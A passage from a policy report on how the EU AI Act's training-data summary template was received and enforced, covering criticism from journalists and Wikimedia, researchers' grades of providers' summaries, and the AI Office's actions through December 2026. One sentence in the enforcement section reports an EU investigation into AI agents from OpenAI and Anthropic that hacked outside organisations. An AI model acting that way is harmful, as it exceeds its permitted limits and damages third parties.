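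Warso calls the timetable a "loophole", because the models that dominated the market in 2025, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, got two more years. Providers might also present a new model as an update of an old one to stay within the grace period. That worry is reasonable, because the notice has no test for telling a new model from an update. Some delay for older models is easier to defend, because their developers may not have kept the records that the template requires.

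### Journalists' objections and the Commission's defence

Journalists judged the template more harshly, mainly because they wanted evidence for lawsuits. The European Federation of Journalists says in *AI* (2025) that the Commission caved in to Big Tech, and objects that providers have to reveal only the top 10 percent of scraped domains. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV said that authors had been given "stones instead of bread". A coalition of creators' groups, including the federation, said the template does not reveal enough about "the majority of copyright works" used in training.

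The creators are right on that last point, since the template doesn't require providers to identify individual works. Large newspapers will probably find their domains in the summary of any provider that scraped them directly, but a freelance reporter with a small website probably won't and has to rely on the voluntary request procedure.

The European Federation of Journalists is less accurate in saying that companies can avoid the duty by invoking trade secrets. The Commission itself weighed trade secrecy against disclosure when it decided how much each section of the template should reveal. A provider can say little about its licences because the template requires little, but it cannot cite trade secrets to leave the domain list blank.

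The Commission defends the template as a "common minimal baseline", which providers may exceed. It argues that a list of works would go beyond what the Act means by a "summary", and that a short, uniform form limits the burden on small firms. The legal argument is fairly strong, because the recital rules out a "technically detailed" document. But a list of licensors would be neither long nor technical, so the decision to require only two tick-box answers about licensed data rests on trade secrets alone.

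In its *General FAQ*, the Commission goes further and says the summary should help rightsholders better assess how far providers respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. The summary will help them notice a crawler that ignores a common opt-out protocol, if the provider admits it. But it won't prove that the crawler ignored their own opt-out, because the template doesn't require the dates of individual visits.

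### Wikimedia Europe's silence

Wikimedia Europe has no known verdict on the template. In their July 2025 report, Dimi and Michele cover the Code of Practice, list the companies that had signed it and refer readers to COMMUNIA's "excellent assessment" for more, but they do not mention the template. They may have written the report before the template came out on 24 July, as the latest item they link to, COMMUNIA's assessment, dates from 21 July. Because the assessment predates the template, their praise for it can't count as a view on the template.

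Dimitrov's review of the association's work in early September did not mention the template either, nor did Wikimedia Europe's report for October 2025. The September report, described as "gigantic" in the October one, has not been found and may include a comment on the template.

In January 2026 the association commented on the report calling for an itemised list of protected works, just after the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had adopted it. COMMUNIA (2026) counted the report's transparency demands among its major concerns. Dimi and Michele welcomed the committee's view that the text and data mining exceptions cover AI training, but did not comment on the list. Their February report covers other topics.

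One likely reason, besides the small staff and the lack of an agreed position on AI, is how the association chooses its work. Dimitrov says that much Wikimedia advocacy applies the "Wikipedia Test", under which a law is bad if it makes it harder for projects like Wikipedia to exist. The template puts no duty on Wikipedia, so the association has little to object to.

The template does well on the main demands of the 2023 joint statement, though this is the report's analysis and not Wikimedia Europe's own judgement. It covers all training data, whether or not copyright protects it, and requires no list of individual works. It also presupposes the text and data mining exceptions, since it includes a question on how providers respected the opt-outs under them.

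The template met the other demands less fully. It lets small firms list fewer domains but makes no separate allowance for non-commercial and open-source developers. The signatories had welcomed the idea of making developers disclose their copyright policies, but the template only encourages a summary of the policy, though it does require an account of opt-out measures. They had also asked for clarity, but the domain rule, unlike the 3 percent threshold, is unclear.

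The template does less well at making sources traceable, which Wikimedia Europe said in May 2025 that it wanted. Editors can expect to find Wikipedia in a summary if a large provider scraped it directly, but they may find only a general description if the provider downloaded the same text as a dataset.

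## What AI companies published, August 2025 to December 2026

For seven months after the duty took effect in August 2025, researchers could not find a summary from any leading AI company. When enforcement began in August 2026, no provider had named the websites it crawled. By early December 2026, researchers had found 80 summaries, including several each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but most of the large companies' summaries are vague.

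### Open Future's check in December 2025

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) takes its title from three model families that came out after the duty to publish summaries began: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and the 3-series of the French company Mistral. Warso and Keller found no summaries for them, only short passages about training data in the models' technical documents. OpenAI wrote one sentence, which mentions public internet data and data from partners, users and human trainers. Google and Mistral wrote somewhat more, and Mistral disclosed that it had trained on users' exchanges with its chatbot Le Chat. None of the passages names a dataset, crawler or website. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice, in which they acknowledged the duty.

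Warso and Keller suggest that the companies were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish first while the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. The dates fit this explanation. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

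They also suspect the companies didn't want to admit that they all train on much the same material, which is all the public data they can get. If so, properly completed forms would list nearly the same domains and reveal no real secrets. This remains a guess, because nobody had published such a list when enforcement began.

Lawsuits are another likely reason for vague disclosures. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to keep quiet about their data. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the disclosures may expose providers to legal risk. A company that expects to be sued has reason to be vague even if its competitors already know what data it uses.

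### Grading the first summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) develops a way to grade the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz co-wrote the blueprint and works for Mozilla, which funded the project. The three have a stake in the debate, but they grade providers against the official template, not the blueprint.

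The researchers broke the form down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An answer earns 1 point if sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient and none otherwise. They weight the points by the question's importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which measures whether readers could act on what they learn. The researchers convert the scores to percentages and then to letter grades from A to F.

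A January 2026 search for public summaries of training data from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI found none. A wider search found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not labelled as the official summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
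| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left out whole sections of its training data summary. When asked whether it had trained on public data, it answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported in March 2026 that all four providers with proper summaries had small or open-source models.

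There are reasons to be cautious about the high grades. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory, to reward extra detail, but skip questions that don't apply to a model. Bria AI reported that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires hardly any disclosure, so it could earn an A for usefulness while revealing little. The researchers also describe the overall score as an average of the section scores. That would give SmolLM3 86 percent for transparency, but the published score is 82.5 percent, so some sections seem to count for more than others. Because the researchers did not have access to all the training data, a good mark for correctness does not prove that an answer is true.

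In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can publish good summaries, well-funded companies can too. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer that uses only public datasets can answer "no" to the questions about crawling, licences and user data, and has fewer secrets to protect. But the argument holds for simple facts such as a crawler's name, which a large company certainly knows.

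### The count when enforcement began

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The researchers had found 39 summaries and assessed 38 of them, despite the title. They thought another 20 models needed one, not counting older models with a deadline in 2027. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published summaries by then, but MiniMax was the only Chinese provider that had. Typical grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

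Many providers left out details that would have helped outsiders check where the training data came from. Most reported using Common Crawl, an archive that periodically publishes new crawls, but didn't specify the version, so Wikipedia's editors can't look up which copies of their articles a model might have been trained on. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners don't know which ones to block. No provider named any of the domains it had crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the researchers found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

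Other answers were too vague to use. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it filtered the data for that particular model.

It was also often unclear which models a summary covered. Google published one document for a whole family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, and these often differed in important ways. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the law may not require a second one if Luna is the base model for Sol. OpenAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applied its disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so readers cannot tell how far the next version's data differs.

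The summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page instead of with the models' documentation, and the researchers found some of the other companies' pages almost by accident.

### The count in December 2026

By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the researchers had graded 64. It also listed 46 models without a summary.

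| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D to D+ | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

Small open developers still got the best grades. The French company Pleias got an A+ in both categories for its Baguettotron and Monad models, and OpenLLM France got an A and an A+ for Luciole Base. DeepSeek also released DeepSeek-V4 openly, but got only a D+ in both categories.

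The number of summaries had roughly doubled since August, but the share of models with one had changed little. In August, 39 of the 59 models or model families that the researchers thought needed a summary had one (66 percent). In December, 80 of 126 did (63 percent). These figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers had since decided to treat some related models as separate. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 ungraded summaries, several of them for old Phi models whose summaries were not due until August 2027.

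The count of missing summaries is probably too low because it includes no Chinese models. In August, the researchers noted recent releases by Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Huawei but found no summaries for any of them. By December, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had joined MiniMax in publishing summaries.

### What the AI Office did

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler described supervision until then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that the regulators had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

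Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. By her account, a company with a vague summary could avoid a formal request by answering the informal questions. Companies must reply to formal requests and risk a fine if they ignore a repeated one. The AI Accountability Lab reported in early December that the Office was investigating compliance with the summary duty, but no fine over a summary is publicly known.

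Regulators also have more urgent matters than the summaries. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That month, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) noted criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Blankvoort and colleagues had warned early on that the Office might prioritise other duties.

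The Office opened a complaint tool in August. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, any person or organisation can use it to report a suspected breach that falls under the Office's authority. A Wikimedia affiliate could therefore complain about a missing domain list without first proving that a company had infringed anyone's copyright.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the duty to publish summaries did not change. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval in June. The amendments that Yicai lists delay the rules for high-risk systems and ban some sexual content, but do not affect the summaries. The Commission had reserved the option of reviewing the template before enforcement began. In December the AI Accountability Lab was still recommending changes for a future revision,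 including clearer guidance for providers.

### GPT-5.5 and Bielik compared

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 and SpeakLeash's for Bielik, a Polish language model, show how much a summary's usefulness depends on what the provider volunteers. SpeakLeash used an optional field to say that its data came partly from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken in Poland. This is more useful to Wikipedia's editors than a domain list, which would not show the language edition. SpeakLeash was less helpful about its public datasets, referring readers to outside papers instead of describing the data in the form.

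OpenAI's summary does not include a list of crawled domains where Wikipedia's editors could look for their site. In AI Accountability Lab's scorecard, the answers on crawling get 73 percent for transparency but only 24 percent for usefulness. The two scores can differ this much because a provider can answer most questions about its crawlers clearly and still not tell website owners whether it copied their pages.

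It is less clear whether SpeakLeash crawled websites at all. In a July 2026 blog post, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard records that it did not. But Blankvoort and colleagues marked down Bielik's crawling section for incomplete answers, which suggests they thought the questions applied. The form isn't working well if careful readers understand it differently on such a basic point.

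OpenAI ticked the highest band for the amount of training text, over 10 trillion tokens, and SpeakLeash ticked the middle one. The bands separate the two models, but the comparison is unreliable. SpeakLeash describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model and only has to report the data it added, so its band may leave out most of the text used to train the finished model.

The bands hardly distinguish between the larger models. Maynard compared 11 entries and found six in the highest band, five in the middle one and none in the lowest. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same band as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5. Developers can train a small model on a great deal of text, so this is not a mistake. But readers can't tell from the band whether a company used 12 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

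Maynard thought that the leading companies that had not published summaries by July were mostly using the longer deadline for older models. Mistral's 3-series came out in December 2025, too late to qualify for the longer deadline, and Mistral has since published summaries for it. The better explanation for Mistral's delay is that it was waiting for enforcement to begin.

### Can disclosure work?

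In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that laws on training data often fail for three reasons, which they call disclosure fallacies. Lawmakers may require information that doesn't serve their stated goal (the specification gap). There may be no check on whether companies disclose what they should (the enforcement gap). Even accurate information may not change what developers do or what the public understands (the impact gap).

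The specification gap is plain in the EU's rules, which require descriptions of a dataset but not access to it, a distinction Shen and colleagues make. Access could mean the whole dataset, a sample, or a search tool for checking whether a particular document is included. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs something like the search tool, because she couldn't find out even from a summary as good as the one for Apertus. The closest thing to such a tool in the EU system is the voluntary request procedure for website owners.

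The summaries still have some use. A researcher can partly tell from Bielik's summary, for example, whether the model was trained on legal texts or regional languages.

Companies published more summaries as the deadline approached, probably because of the threat of fines. Accuracy is harder to enforce than publication. Shen and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, so outsiders can't reliably infer the training data from a model's answers. The AI Office, unlike outsiders, can demand internal documents, but it doesn't check individual works. Rightsholders therefore still have to prove in court that a company used their work, as the Law Society of Ireland notes.

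There is little evidence yet on the impact gap. One of the few visible responses came from the Swiss AI Initiative, which met Blankvoort and colleagues and promised to consider their comments in its next summary. Its summary for Apertus v1.5 got a B+ for transparency, slightly worse than the A for its first summary. Even a better summary would not show that a developer had changed how it collects data.

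Orr goes further, arguing that even a full list of sources would not explain why a company chose them, and that outsiders need the reasons to challenge the choice. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers select pages, and Orr cites research showing that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. This could matter to Wikipedia's smaller language editions. But it is a weak argument against asking for lists, because people can hardly question why a company used a source if they don't know the company used it.

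### What Wikimedia organisations asked for instead

The Wikimedia Foundation called on AI companies to credit Wikipedia and to pay for large-scale access to its content. Wikimedia Europe complained about bot traffic, and Wikimedia Switzerland produced reports with Open Future. None of the three is known to have used an AI company's training-data summary or to have asked for better summaries.

These demands don't depend on the summaries. The template has no field for attribution, and the Foundation can see bot traffic in its own server logs. The crawler names could help the Foundation identify the company behind an unfamiliar bot, but only if providers fill in that field. Blankvoort and colleagues mention Wikimedia among the groups defending the open web, and complain that participants in these disputes give too little attention to what is in the training data.

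The summaries could help most with the demand for payment. Warso and Keller argue that if the forms showed that every major model relies on the same public sources, lawmakers should worry less about retrofitting copyright law and more about sharing the profits with the people who maintain those sources. Wikipedia would be an obvious candidate for a share. To make that case from the summaries, the Foundation would need the domain lists that providers have left out. Figures for how much text came from each site would also help, but the template doesn't require them.
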